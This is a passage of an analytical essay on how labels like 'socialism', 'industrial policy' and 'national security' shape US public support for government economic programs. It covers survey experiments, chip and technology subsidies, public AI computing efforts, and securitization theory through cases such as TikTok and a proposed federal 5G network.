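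Readers judged the same criticism fair or unfair depending on which system it blamed. Among people favorable to socialism, the predicted chance of calling the article a fair portrayal was 18% when it blamed socialism and 82% when it blamed capitalism. Among people hostile to socialism, the figures were 50% and 33%. But which version people read made little difference to their policy support, whether or not they detested socialism. Republicans were about 21% more supportive than Democrats whichever version they read.

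That last result is weaker than it looks because the researchers measured support for the bill by asking whether people approved of and were satisfied with the government's response to the coronavirus. Donald Trump was president, so the answers probably reflected views of Trump more than views of a spending bill, and one article could hardly change views of Trump. The fairness result does not have this problem. It suggests that the word "socialism" sorts people into camps very efficiently, which it could do without changing their minds about a program.

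### Why a party poll found a 10-point shift

A poll from the same summer seems to show the opposite. The Tarrance Group, a Republican polling firm, interviewed 1,000 registered voters in 30 congressional districts for the American Action Network, a center-right advocacy group. The network's *New Survey Research* (2019) reported that the label "socialist" increased opposition to "leading liberal policies" by a net 10 points.

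American Action Network's *Fighting Socialism* (2019) reports responses to a question about general political approaches, not any particular policy. The question asked people to choose between conservatives in Congress, who wanted less regulation and "more freedom and economic opportunity", and liberals in Congress, who wanted government to have more control and to balance out inequality. When it described the liberals as pursuing a "socialist agenda", 65% sided with the conservatives and 26% with the liberals. The slides report that the label added 3 points to the conservative side and took 7 from the liberal side, so the split without it must have been about 62% to 33%. The conservative lead therefore grew from 29 points to 39, a net shift of 10 points.

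Reporting the change in a gap makes an effect look larger, because a person who switches sides counts twice. Here, most of the movement was from the liberals to uncertainty, and the conservatives gained only 3 points. According to The Washington Times (2019), much of the shift came from Democrats who liked proposals less when the label was attached.

Chance could also explain much of the shift. If half the sample heard each version, the margin of error on a change in the gap is about 11 points, slightly more than the shift. The liberals' 7-point loss is a little less likely to be due to chance, with a margin of error near 6 points. The slides also report a 20-point movement among Hispanic voters, but a poll of 1,000 people in those districts would include too few of them to measure this reliably.

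For the well-known policies, the poll tested claims about consequences rather than the word "socialist", and respondents heard no counterarguments. Support for Medicare for All, a single government health insurance plan, fell from 41% to 34% after they heard that it would bring doctor shortages and longer waits. Support for the Green New Deal, a plan to combine clean energy with jobs and social programs, fell from 48% to 32% after they heard that it could cost $93 trillion. Based on these results, the group urged conservatives to explain what the policies would do.

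The sponsor matters too, though there is no reason to think anyone falsified the answers. Splinter's hostile article *Turns Out Socialism Polls Badly When You Tell People It'll Be Horrible* pointed out that the network is affiliated with the Congressional Leadership Fund, which works to elect House Republicans. A sponsor like this chooses the districts (here Trump strongholds, battlegrounds and suburbs), the wording and which results to put in a headline. Academic researchers make such choices too, but Ozer and colleagues published a null result that would have been of little use to a campaign.

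A Democratic firm tested similar wording that April for a sponsor with the opposite motive. *Messaging Climate Action in 2020 Battlegrounds* (2019) reports the survey of 2,126 likely voters, conducted for EDF Action, the political arm of an environmental group. Respondents first read Republican attacks on their Democratic member of Congress over the Green New Deal. Some then read a reply in which the member opposed the plan because of its economic provisions, and others read the same reply with the added words "they get too close to socialism for my liking".

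Support for the Green New Deal afterwards was 48% in both groups. With the phrase, favorable views of the politician exceeded unfavorable ones by 7 points, and 31% said that "socialist" described the politician well. Without it, favorable and unfavorable views were level, and 39% said that "socialist" fit. With perhaps 700 voters per version, the difference in favorability could be chance, but the difference in how many chose "socialist" probably is not. The label seems to have affected views of the politician but not support for the policy.

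| Test | What carried the label | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozer and colleagues, welfare policies | Three familiar programs | The same programs linked to capitalist countries | 0.03 points lower on a 7-point scale, not detectable |
| Ozer and colleagues, stimulus article | Criticism of the Covid-19 stimulus | The same criticism blaming capitalism | Little change in approval of the government's response |
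| American Action Network | The general agenda of liberals in Congress | The same choice without the label | Gap between the sides grew by 10 points |
| EDF Action | A Democrat's reason for opposing the Green New Deal | The same reason without the label | Support for the plan unchanged; the member's net favorability 7 points higher |

The results conflict less than the headlines do. The word "socialism" had no visible effect on views of policies that people could judge for themselves, but it had some effect when it described politicians or a vague governing philosophy, about which respondents had little other information. Both versions of the American Action Network question also named liberals and conservatives, which gave respondents a party cue that the label may have strengthened.

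The comparison condition could also explain part of the difference. Ozer and colleagues compared the socialist wording with "capitalist" wording, never with no label, because they reasoned that "capitalist" would push people the opposite way and make any effect easier to see. That works for respondents who like capitalism and dislike socialism. But if "capitalist" also puts some people off, the two labels could both lower support by a similar amount, and the comparison would show no effect. The network compared the socialist label with no label, which is closer to what an opponent does by adding the word to a debate.

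Few people have settled views on public AI programs, so these programs are more like the vague agenda than like Social Security. The socialist label could therefore affect them more than it affects free college, at least until they have users, as the TVA had by 1953. This is a guess, because none of these tests covered a new technology program.

### How views of the word have moved

The charge also now reaches a public that views socialism more favorably than it did in 2010, when Gallup began asking Americans whether their image of socialism is positive or negative. The share answering "positive" was 36% in 2010, 39% in 2025 and 43% in 2026, as Rothschild (2026) reports in *Americans' embrace of socialism reaches record high*. Among Democrats it rose from 50% in 2010 to 65% in 2026. Among Republicans it is 14%, up from a low of 9% in 2019. The increase over the past year came entirely from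 independents, 45% of whom now view socialism positively.

Views of capitalism have shifted too. According to Gallup's *Image of Capitalism Slips to 54% in U.S* (2025), 42% of Democrats viewed capitalism positively that year, compared with 74% of Republicans. Among Democrats under 50, the figure fell from 54% in 2010 to 31% in 2025 (Thomson-Deveaux, *Being called a 'capitalist' is the new 'socialist' among young people*, 2025). An experiment that used "capitalist" as its comparison would face a bigger problem today than in 2019.

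Labels also affect how Americans view capitalism. In the 2025 survey, 81% viewed "free enterprise" positively, 27 points more than "capitalism", although the two terms describe much the same economy. Gallup's *How Americans View Capitalism, Socialism and Free Enterprise*, which reports a later survey, suggests one reason. When asked for drawbacks, 23% said that capitalism favors the rich or creates too much inequality, but only 9% said so of free enterprise. When asked what was good about socialism, 30% of Americans and 54% of Republicans said "nothing", the most common single answer. People who did see something good mostly mentioned a safety net (26%) or equality (23%), and few mentioned government control.

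Measured support for socialism depends on the pollster. YouGov's August poll found that 31% of Americans viewed socialism favorably and 43% unfavorably, while 26% said they did not know. Gallup's question leaves few people undecided, and some of YouGov's undecided respondents would presumably have told Gallup "positive". Comparing a figure from one pollster with a later figure from the other would therefore create a false trend.

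Americans support some large government programs much more than they support socialism. In June 2026 YouGov found that 52% of Americans would replace private health insurance with a single government plan, and 30% would not. Free college tuition had 55% support and government-built housing 57%, but only 32% viewed socialism favorably, and 8% called themselves socialists. Among Republicans, 30% supported the government health plan, about twice the share who view socialism positively in Gallup's polling.

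The gap between these numbers is not a reliable measure of the harm done by the label. A question about free tuition mentions a benefit and usually leaves out the taxes, whereas a question about socialism brings to mind whatever people have heard about it. The American Action Network's poll described free college as part of a "socialist agenda" that would force taxpayers "to foot the entire bill", and 27% were in favor. That is half the support YouGov found, but besides the label, the polls also differed in year, in the voters surveyed and in whether they mentioned taxpayers.

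Politicians have adjusted their language to numbers like these. After Democrats lost House seats in 2020, Representative Abigail Spanberger of Virginia told colleagues never to use the word "socialism" again. By the summer of 2026, some Republicans doubted that the word still worked as an attack. Washington Examiner's *Memo urges Republicans to tie Democrats to communism* (2026) describes advice to House Republicans to link socialism with communism, which voters find more alarming. Santaliz and Nichols (2026) reported in *House GOP's top messenger* that Lisa McClain, who runs the House Republicans' messaging, said in September that the socialism attack "doesn't really resonate" but that "communism" does.

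McClain was talking about general elections. A Republican senator deciding whether to support a public stake in AI companies also has to win a primary, where about one in seven voters views socialism positively.

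## Industrial policy from the 1980s to public computing for AI

Supporters of industrial policy chose that name themselves, whereas opponents supplied the hostile labels in the fights over public power and net neutrality. The term means government action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, purchases, loans, protection or ownership. Many Democrats argued for it openly in the early 1980s and then dropped the name. For most of the next four decades, politicians of both parties who wanted such measures called them something else.

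### How the name lost, 1980 to 1984

During the 1970s, American manufacturers lost ground to Japan in steel, cars and electronics. Many American writers credited Japan's success to its trade and industry ministry, which steered loans and technology toward favored industries. In August 1980, a few months before he lost the election, President Carter proposed a board of business and labor leaders to advise on reviving industry. The banker Felix Rohatyn wanted to bring back the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender of the 1930s. John LaFalce, a Democratic representative from New York, held long hearings in 1983 and wrote a bill for a council to set industrial priorities and a bank to finance them. A House committee approved the bill in 1984, but the full House never voted on it.

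The historian Otis Graham tells this story in *Losing Time* (1992) and regrets the outcome. He argued that the United States had always had an industrial policy, made up of tariffs, tax breaks, defense contracts and farm research that nobody coordinated, and that the real choice was whether to run it deliberately. Supporters disagreed about what "industrial policy" meant. Unions wanted help for steel and car plants, while some younger Democrats wanted to back electronics, so an opponent could attack whichever version an audience liked less.

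The Reagan administration opposed industrial policy, and its Council of Economic Advisers argued against it in a chapter of the 1984 *Economic Report of the President*. The same administration had pressed Japan to limit car exports and had raised tariffs on heavy motorcycles to protect Harley-Davidson, so it objected to a planning agency with a budget more than to helping particular industries. Reagan also appointed a commission on industrial "competitiveness", a word that both parties soon preferred to "industrial policy".

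Walter Mondale, the Democratic presidential candidate in 1984, largely kept the term "industrial policy" out of his campaign. The attacks on it may have influenced him, but by then the economy was growing at about 7% a year, and voters had less reason to want a rescue plan, whatever it was called.

### What "picking winners" means

The best-known critic was a Democrat, Charles Schultze, who had chaired Carter's Council of Economic Advisers. In a 1983 article, he argued that officials cannot know in advance which industries will succeed, and that investors who risk their own money have more reason to find out. If a project looks profitable, investors will pay for it anyway and the subsidy is wasted. If it does not, the subsidy probably pays for a failure. Schultze also expected Congress to spread the money across districts and to protect declining plants because their workers vote, so a program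 meant to support promising industries would end up supporting declining ones.

The usual reply is that a company does not get all the benefits of its research. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would earn the company $90 million, while competitors and customers who learn from it would gain another $50 million. No company would pay for it, even though the country would be $40 million better off. Government therefore has a reason to fund some projects that investors sensibly reject.

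This argument answers Schultze's first point better than his second. Officials have to tell the project above from one that would also earn $90 million but teach nobody anything, and the applicant has an incentive to exaggerate the wider benefits. The argument also implies that "picking winners" is a poor description of the task. A program with no failures is probably paying for projects that investors would have funded anyway, so failures alone do not prove that officials chose badly.

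### Sematech and the defense budget

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies were overtaking American ones in memory chips. In early 1987 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. It recommended that the Defense Department help pay for a manufacturing research institute. Fourteen chip companies formed Sematech that year, and Congress included the federal share of its funding in the annual defense bill, which Reagan signed in December.

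The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave Sematech about $100 million a year for the first five years and somewhat less afterward, totaling about $850 million by 1996. Member companies paid annual dues of 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The final defense bill passed the Senate easily and the House by a comfortable margin, but those votes are weak evidence of support for Sematech. It was a tiny part of a bill that funded the whole military, so in the final vote, members of Congress who disliked industrial policy could not oppose it without also voting against soldiers' pay.

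American companies regained the lead in world chip sales in the early 1990s, and Sematech's supporters gave it part of the credit. Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan estimated that members earned a 63% return on a sample of its projects. Other causes fit the timing just as well. Intel had left memory chips for processors, Japan's economy had slumped, South Korean firms were undercutting Japanese ones, and a 1986 trade agreement had partly opened Japan's market.

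In a 1996 paper, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared members of Sematech, the federally subsidized chip research consortium, with other American chip companies and found that members cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year. They thought the most likely reason was that members had stopped duplicating one another's work. That would make Sematech useful, but it would also weaken the case for the subsidy, because companies that save money by sharing research have a reason to share it without a subsidy. Smaller chip companies complained that the dues and the research agenda suited the large ones, and three members left in 1992 and 1993. The consortium stopped taking federal money after 1996 and continued without it.

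### The Advanced Technology Program

Congress created a civilian counterpart, the Advanced Technology Program, in a 1988 trade law. Run by the Commerce Department, it shared the cost of early, risky research with companies that won a competition. The program's budget grew from $10 million in 1990 to about $340 million in 1995, after President Clinton made it a centerpiece of his technology policy.

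When Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, they called the Advanced Technology Program "corporate welfare" and tried to abolish it. The House voted repeatedly to eliminate its funding, the Senate usually restored some of the money, and President George W. Bush later proposed closing the program. Congress replaced it in 2007 with a smaller program and stopped funding that one in 2011. The original program supported more than 800 projects with over $2 billion.

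The quality of the work does not explain the difference in treatment very well. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, judged the program effective in 2001. But Congress's auditors examined three of the program's projects in 2000 and found that private companies had been doing similar research in every case, an example of what Schultze objected to.

The name can't be the whole explanation either, since "Advanced Technology Program" is about as bland as "Sematech". The difference was partly that the Advanced Technology Program had its own line in the Commerce Department's budget, which opponents could delete without touching anything else. The Pentagon could also say that it needed chips, while the civilian program served many industries and had no single customer to defend it. Clinton's enthusiasm probably hurt the program too, because Republicans came to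 see it as his.

### Block's hidden developmental state

In *Swimming Against the Current* (2008), the sociologist Fred Block argued from cases like these that the United States had become a "developmental state" in the 1980s, just as its leaders were denouncing the idea. Political scientists use the term for governments, such as Japan's after World War II, that deliberately promote new industries. The American version worked through scattered offices instead of one ministry. Officials chose technical problems and paid groups to solve them, kept some money for ideas from outside, introduced researchers to companies, and removed obstacles such as missing standards. Besides Sematech, Block pointed to DARPA, the national laboratories and a 1982 law, signed by Reagan, that reserved part of federal research budgets for small businesses.

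Block thought this system stayed hidden because Republicans were publicly committed to free markets and Democrats had stopped defending the alternative. Staying hidden let programs grow without a fight over principle, but he thought it also made funding unstable, kept the public from debating priorities, and led voters to credit private companies with technologies that taxpayers had helped to pay for.

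The Advanced Technology Program shows the first drawback, and DARPA was vulnerable too. In 1990 the agency invested $4 million in a small chip company called Gazelle Microcircuits, and the first Bush administration soon moved its director, Craig Fields, to another job. Officials did not cite the investment as the reason, but press reports at the time attributed the move to Fields's support for industrial policy. Defense funding seems to have protected industrial policy mainly when it drew little attention.

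Evidence on whether people credit the government for benefits comes from outside technology. Suzanne Mettler, a political scientist, found in *The Submerged State* (2011) that 60% of people who had claimed the tax deduction for mortgage interest said they had never used a government social program. People who do not notice a benefit are unlikely to defend it. Subsidies for chipmakers are even further from most voters' lives than a tax deduction.

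Critics reply that the system was never hidden, since Congress published the budgets and newspapers covered the annual fight over the Advanced Technology Program. In *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi criticize a related claim by the economist Mariana Mazzucato, and their objections apply to Block too. They argue that such accounts collect the successes and leave out the failures, and that they treat a federal grant somewhere in a product's history as though it had produced the product. A Republican who favors military research and opposes grants to companies may also have a consistent position that Block mistakes for concealment.

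Block's account is strongest on why programs ended up where they did, but it gives weaker support for the idea that hostility to the name "industrial policy" put them there. The Pentagon had its own reasons to want American chips and had been buying them since the 1960s, long before anyone had to avoid the term.

### Solyndra and the CHIPS Act

Solyndra, a California maker of solar panels, received a $535 million federal loan guarantee in 2009. President Obama visited its factory in 2010, and the company went bankrupt in September 2011, after the price of ordinary panels collapsed. Republicans made it their standard example of government picking losers, and in 2012 the House passed the "No More Solyndras Act", which the Senate never took up.

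A Republican Congress had created the loan program in 2005, and the same office lent $465 million to the carmaker Tesla, which repaid it ahead of schedule in 2013. By late 2014 the program had collected more in interest than it had lost on bad loans, though that comparison makes the program look better than it was, because the government has to borrow the money it lends and taxpayers carry the risk. Solyndra's failure became much better known than Tesla's repayment, because opponents had a reason to publicize the failure and Tesla had little reason to advertise the help.

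Eleven years after the bankruptcy, Congress approved about $52 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion to build and equip factories. It also approved a 25% tax credit for investment in the industry. Supporters named the law the CHIPS and Science Act. Earlier versions had been called the Endless Frontier Act, after a famous 1945 report on science, and the United States Innovation and Competition Act.

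| CHIPS and Science Act, July 2022 | Democrats and allied independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Senate (64 to 33) | 47 for, 1 against | 17 for, 32 against |
| House (243 to 187) | 219 for, 0 against, 1 present | 24 for, 187 against |

Bernie Sanders was the only senator on the Democratic side to vote no. He attacked the bill as corporate welfare, the charge Republicans had made against the Advanced Technology Program. Republican supporters such as John Cornyn of Texas and Todd Young of Indiana stressed China and the danger of relying on Taiwan, which made nearly all of the most advanced chips. Democrats made that argument too, and also cited jobs and the chip shortage that had idled car plants. Intel had announced a $20 billion project in Ohio that January, and Ohio's Republican senator, Rob Portman, voted yes.

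The House vote might have been less divided a day earlier. A few hours after the Senate vote, Democratic leaders announced a deal on a large climate and tax bill, and House Republican leaders responded by urging their members to oppose the chip bill, though neither its contents nor its name had changed. Even so, 24 Republicans voted for it, compared with one for a broader House version in February.

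The climate bill became the Inflation Reduction Act, a name that doesn't mention industry, though Meng, in *Free Trade with Exceptions*, calls it one of the largest industrial policy bills ever enacted. No Republican voted for it. In 2025 a Republican Congress ended its tax credits for electric vehicles but raised the chip factory credit from 25% to 35%. The CHIPS Act had passed with some Republican votes and a security argument, so these outcomes don't show whether the votes or the argument protected the chip credit. In March 2025 Trump told Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act, but five months later he used its money to buy the Intel stake.

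### What surveys show about wording

Republican voters seemed to like these measures more than Republican politicians did. Meng cites a 2022 poll in which 65% of voters, including a majority of Republicans, supported government help for chip production. In 2021, 48% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats said the government should identify companies likely to succeed in important industries and subsidize them, which is close to a definition of picking winners.

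*Don't Forget* (McMullan, 2023) reports a poll of Pennsylvania's Republican primary voters by the Alliance for American Manufacturing, which lobbies for such policies. Nearly 90% supported the "Buy America" rules that Biden had signed, and over 90% wanted to keep tariffs on Chinese goods. Voters in swing states disliked "Bidenomics", a name that Biden's campaign had taken from an unfriendly newspaper editorial. The Alliance concluded that Republicans object to the name. But the two findings came from separate polls of different groups. Voters in 2023 may also have taken a question about "Bidenomics" to be about inflation, in which case they could consistently dislike it and like the rules.

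A comparison by American Compass, a conservative think tank that favors industrial policy, looks more direct. Its *Politicians are still selling a “Dream” that voters aren’t buying* reports a YouGov survey of 6,000 adults in autumn 2024. A message headed "economic nationalism" had a net score of +42, compared with +23 for one headed "industrial policy". Among Republicans, the "economic nationalism" message was at least twice as popular.

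The pollster supplied the headings, however, and the two messages made different arguments. The nationalist message blamed imports and low-wage immigration for lost jobs. The industrial policy message criticized chief executives and said that government would have to "get more involved". In the weeks before the 2024 election, a Republican would easily have recognized the nationalist message as Trump's, so it was something like a party cue. The pollster then asked about specific proposals, and two of those attached to the unpopular industrial policy message were among the most popular: a national investment bank for things like chips and minerals, and a rule that products sold in the country have mostly American parts.

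In *Support For Economic Nationalism And Industrial Policy in Diverse Societies*, Kleinberg (2023) described the same policy to about 3,100 people, telling them that Congress had passed billions of dollars in grants and tax credits for manufacturing. Some also read that one goal was to reduce dependence on China. Separately, some read that experts expected hundreds of thousands of new jobs, while others read that machines would do much of the new work.

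| Share who "strongly support" new investment | No mention of China | Dependence on China mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Many new jobs expected | 34% | 45% |
| Much of the work automated | 27% | 35% |

One sentence about China added 11 points in the first row and 8 in the second. With perhaps 775 people in each cell, the margin of error on such differences is about 5 points, so the effect is probably real. Promising jobs instead of automation added 7 to 10 points. The China sentence had a larger effect on people with a strong emotional attachment to the United States. These figures cover only strong support, so some of the increase may have come from people who already supported the policy mildly.

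A security argument did not increase support for an electric car tax credit in *Green Protectionism in the Eyes of the Beholder*, a draft paper by Park (2024). The study analyzed responses from about 2,060 Americans who read about a $5,000 credit. Most versions added that 45% of the car's parts had to be American, and some explained that this would create jobs or make supplies more secure. On a five-point scale, the jobs text raised ratings of the policy's economic benefits by 0.26 points, and the security text raised ratings of its security benefits by 0.22. Overall support hardly changed, with estimated effects of about 0.02 points in either direction.

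Park also told some respondents that all Democrats in Congress had voted for the credit and all Republicans against. Combined with the jobs argument, this lowered support among Democrats by 0.31 points and seemed to raise it among Republicans, the opposite of what most research on party cues predicts. Democrats who worried more about the environment saw more benefits in the credit but supported it less overall, even when they read nothing about American parts. Park suggests that they wanted a stronger policy, but some may have misread the question, which would make this measure of support less reliable.

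Neither experiment used the words "industrial policy". Kleinberg's result suggests that supporters of manufacturing subsidies benefit from mentioning China, while Park's suggests that the benefit depends on the product. By 2024, electric cars were already more closely associated with one party's program than factories in general were.

### Public computing for AI

Training and testing large AI models takes more chips than most universities can afford. Three American programs try to make up the shortfall, and their official names include neither "industrial policy" nor "public ownership".

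| Program | Official description | Main backers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | A public-private effort to widen access to AI research tools | National Science Foundation, members of both parties | Operating, but without a law of its own |
| Genesis Mission | A national effort to speed up science with AI | President Trump, the Energy Department, AI companies | Operating, with its 2027 budget unsettled |
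| CalCompute | A public cloud computing resource | California Democrats, university researchers | Planning, without state funding |

NAIRR, like Sematech, began in a defense bill. The 2021 defense authorization, passed over Trump's veto, set up a task force that recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. A two-year pilot started in January 2024 under a Biden executive order. Trump revoked the order, but the pilot continued, a National Science Foundation spokesman told FedScoop. By September 2026, when the foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations center, the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing and other tools (Bruch (2026), *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The foundation has also started a $100 million program for regional computing hubs (Bennet (2026), *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research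 Infrastructure*). Together, the funding for the center and the hubs is about a twentieth of what the task force recommended.

A bill called the CREATE AI Act would write NAIRR into law. In *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, the four sponsors each give a different reason for the bill. Young, a Republican, begins with China. Mike Rounds, also a Republican, says it will help carry out Trump's AI plan. Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, stresses safeguards, and Cory Booker, also a Democrat, wants research that is not "shaped only by a small number of large companies". The reasons do not divide strictly by party. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor in the House, promised to "democratize access" through "a shared national infrastructure" in Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under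 Biden* (2025).

The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 to 0 in June 2026, and LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) shows no later action. The committee had also advanced a version in September 2024, as Axios (2024) reported, but that version expired when the Congress ended. This one will also expire unless the House and Senate pass it by early January. Its sponsors have avoided a partisan fight but have not persuaded congressional leaders to give it floor time, perhaps because few people care about it.

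The Genesis Mission has much stronger backing from the president. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, with comparisons to the Manhattan Project, and the Energy Department aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the contributors. Much of the companies' pledge is credit for their own products, so it is hard to compare with cash.

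By the definition above, this is industrial policy, though it leaves the companies in private hands. Its funding is still unsettled, even though it has a Republican sponsor and is described as a national mission. Both Republican-controlled chambers rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office at the Energy Department. A Senate draft in November would provide up to about $468 million for related work in three offices, and Congress has until December 11 to agree. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, told FedScoop that it cannot reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own". He has denied reports that the department is diverting other research money to it.

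CalCompute comes closest to public ownership. California's legislature first approved it in 2024 in an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed for other reasons, and again in the 2025 safety law that he signed. In November 2026 a state agency recommended that the public own and operate it, partly so that independent researchers could test advanced AI systems. The agency would pay for it with a surcharge on the fees developers pay to outside auditors.

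But the state has not provided the money. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that CalCompute dropped out of the state budget in a May review. An independent group then formed the planning consortium itself, with the agency's approval, and expects to report by January 1. Its director, Daniel Romo, wants to "reintroduce some democracy into this technology". Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers, so Republican attacks on public ownership cannot easily explain the missing funds. In June, Newsom announced that state agencies could use Anthropic's Claude at half price.

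## National security as a reason for exceptional measures

Congress funded Sematech and the CHIPS Act partly because supporters argued that the military needed American chips. Officials sometimes also use this argument to seek permission to act in secret, skip the usual procedures or impose terms on a single company. National security differs from frames such as jobs or fairness because many statutes give the president extra powers when security is at stake. An official who can rely on one of those statutes may not need to persuade voters.

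### Securitization theory

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how an issue becomes a security issue through a process they called securitization. This means presenting the issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable.

Suppose a defense minister wants to get rid of foreign-built cranes in the country's ports. The minister claims that a foreign power could shut down the cranes in a war and that the country could not survive the blockade. A defense minister is well placed to make this claim because people expect to hear about threats from that office. The claim is a "securitizing move", which succeeds if the relevant audience, perhaps parliament, accepts it. The government can then take measures outside normal politics, such as seizing the cranes at once and keeping the evidence secret. In other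 cases, the thing under threat could be an economy, a national identity or the environment rather than the state.

The theory borrows from the philosophy of language the idea that some statements are also actions. Someone who says "I promise" has made a promise, and similarly, an official who calls something a security matter helps make it one. The theory can therefore be applied without deciding whether the cranes are dangerous. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally saw securitization as a failure to handle a problem through ordinary politics, and usually preferred to return issues to open debate.

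Critics complained early on that the concept of the audience was too vague. Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that the success of a security claim depends more on the audience's mood, the circumstances and the speaker's power than on the form of the words. Paul Roe, who studied Britain's decision to invade Iraq, distinguished the public, whose approval gives a government moral support, from parliament, whose vote gives it formal authority. In the United States, the audience that matters might be the House, a federal judge or a few officials.

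Didier Bigo raised a different objection, that much security policy comes from the daily routines of police, border guards and database managers, without any dramatic speech. This fits American law well, since an export official can block a sale under a statute that has been in force for years. Nobody has to accept a new claim, and it is hard to say whether the measure is exceptional.

The theory is also difficult to test. If researchers treat government action as evidence that an audience accepted a claim, the theory will fit every case after the fact. And because the theory sets aside whether a threat is real, it cannot separate the effect of calling something a threat from the effect of the threat itself. The most useful cases are therefore those in which people agreed about the threat but disagreed about the remedy.

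### TikTok and the American platforms

The Chinese company ByteDance owned TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users. In August 2020 President Trump tried to ban it under emergency powers. Federal judges blocked the ban because the emergency law does not let presidents restrict the exchange of information.

In 2024 Congress considered a bill to make ByteDance sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. Its sponsors, a Republican and a Democrat, warned that the Chinese government could obtain users' data or change what they saw. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 after a classified briefing, and the full House passed it 352 to 65. Republicans voted for it 197 to 15, even though Trump, who was running again, had just come out against a ban. Democrats voted for it 155 to 50. Congress then put a revised version into an aid package for Ukraine,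 Israel and Taiwan, which President Biden signed.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline for a sale. According to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown* (2025), the justices thought Congress had good reason to worry about Chinese data collection, and that TikTok's size and "susceptibility to foreign adversary control" justified singling it out.

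Bills to restrain American platforms did much worse. In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved several, including one, passed by a single vote, that could have forced companies such as Amazon to sell businesses that compete with their own customers. In 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved two milder bills with support from both parties. One would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products, and the other would have loosened Apple's and Google's control of app stores. None of the three got a vote in the full House or Senate.

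In these debates the security argument helped the companies. Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021) describes a letter from 12 former officials, including Leon Panetta, a Democratic defense secretary, and Dan Coats, a Republican director of national intelligence, urging Congress to pause the House bills. The Hill's *Former national security officials warn antitrust bills could help China* quotes their request for "more deliberate analysis" of the effect on competition with China. The American Economic Liberties Project (2021), which campaigns against monopolies, replied that the signers had financial and other ties to the companies and that their argument would protect "domestic monopolists". Fox Business' *Former Trump advisers warn Big Tech breakups could make the US vulnerable* reports that Robert O'Brien and John Ratcliffe, who had held senior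 security posts under Trump, later asked Republican leaders not to support the two milder bills.

The security argument may not have decided both outcomes, even though the forced sale of TikTok passed when the argument favored it and the bills to rein in American companies stalled when former security officials opposed them. ByteDance had few allies in Congress, while the American companies had jobs and buildings in many districts and spent tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying. The platform bills also came up in an earlier Congress, whose leaders never scheduled the votes. Most importantly, a Chinese owner differs from an American one because Chinese law can compel companies to help the intelligence services. A member of Congress could vote to force the sale of TikTok and oppose breaking up Amazon without being influenced by how anyone framed either issue.

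The comparison shows, more narrowly, that Republicans who normally oppose government control of business supported a forced sale on security grounds, even against their party leader's stated wish. This is unusual, given how strongly party cues affect voters in experiments.

Although Congress had described the threat as urgent, Trump told the Justice Department on the first day of his second term not to enforce the TikTok law, and he extended the delay several times. In January 2026, a year later, ByteDance handed control of TikTok's American business to a group of investors that included Oracle, and kept a stake of just under 20%.

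### The government 5G network

In January 2018 reporters published a leaked memo and slides by an official at the National Security Council, which advises the president. The memo proposed that the federal government pay for and build a single network for 5G, then the next generation of mobile service, within three years. According to the memo, a central network would be easier to protect from Chinese spying and would help the United States catch up with Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. The memo compared the project to Eisenhower's interstate highways. It also mentioned an alternative in which wireless companies would build their own networks, as they were already doing.

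All five members of the Federal Communications Commission opposed the plan within about a day. Ajit Pai, the Republican chairman, said the market was better placed than government to drive investment, and called a "nationalized" network a costly distraction. His Republican colleagues Michael O'Rielly and Brendan Carr were at least as dismissive. Of the two Democrats, Jessica Rosenworcel thought the memo had correctly identified a problem but proposed the wrong remedy, and Mignon Clyburn doubted that a federal network was the best way to win the 5G race. Trade groups for phone companies, which had invested billions of dollars in 5G, warned that the plan would slow them down. White House officials played down the memo as an early idea, and its author, the Air Force general Robert Spalding, left the council within days.

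Nobody on the commission denied that China was a threat. In securitization theory's terms, the audience accepted the claim of a threat but rejected the proposed measure, which the simplest version of the theory does not allow for. The Republicans' objection resembled the old charge of socialism, although "nationalized" accurately described what the memo proposed.

The same threat did lead to other measures. In 2019 and 2020 federal regulators barred rural phone companies from buying Huawei equipment with federal subsidies, and Congress later provided almost $1.9 billion to replace equipment they had already installed. Congress accepted government ownership of fissionable material in 1946, when there was no private nuclear industry to displace. In 2018 the country had four national wireless companies, which may explain the failure better than the word "nationalization" does.

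### Encryption controls in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, but in January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found the right one in three and a half hours by using idle computers on campus.

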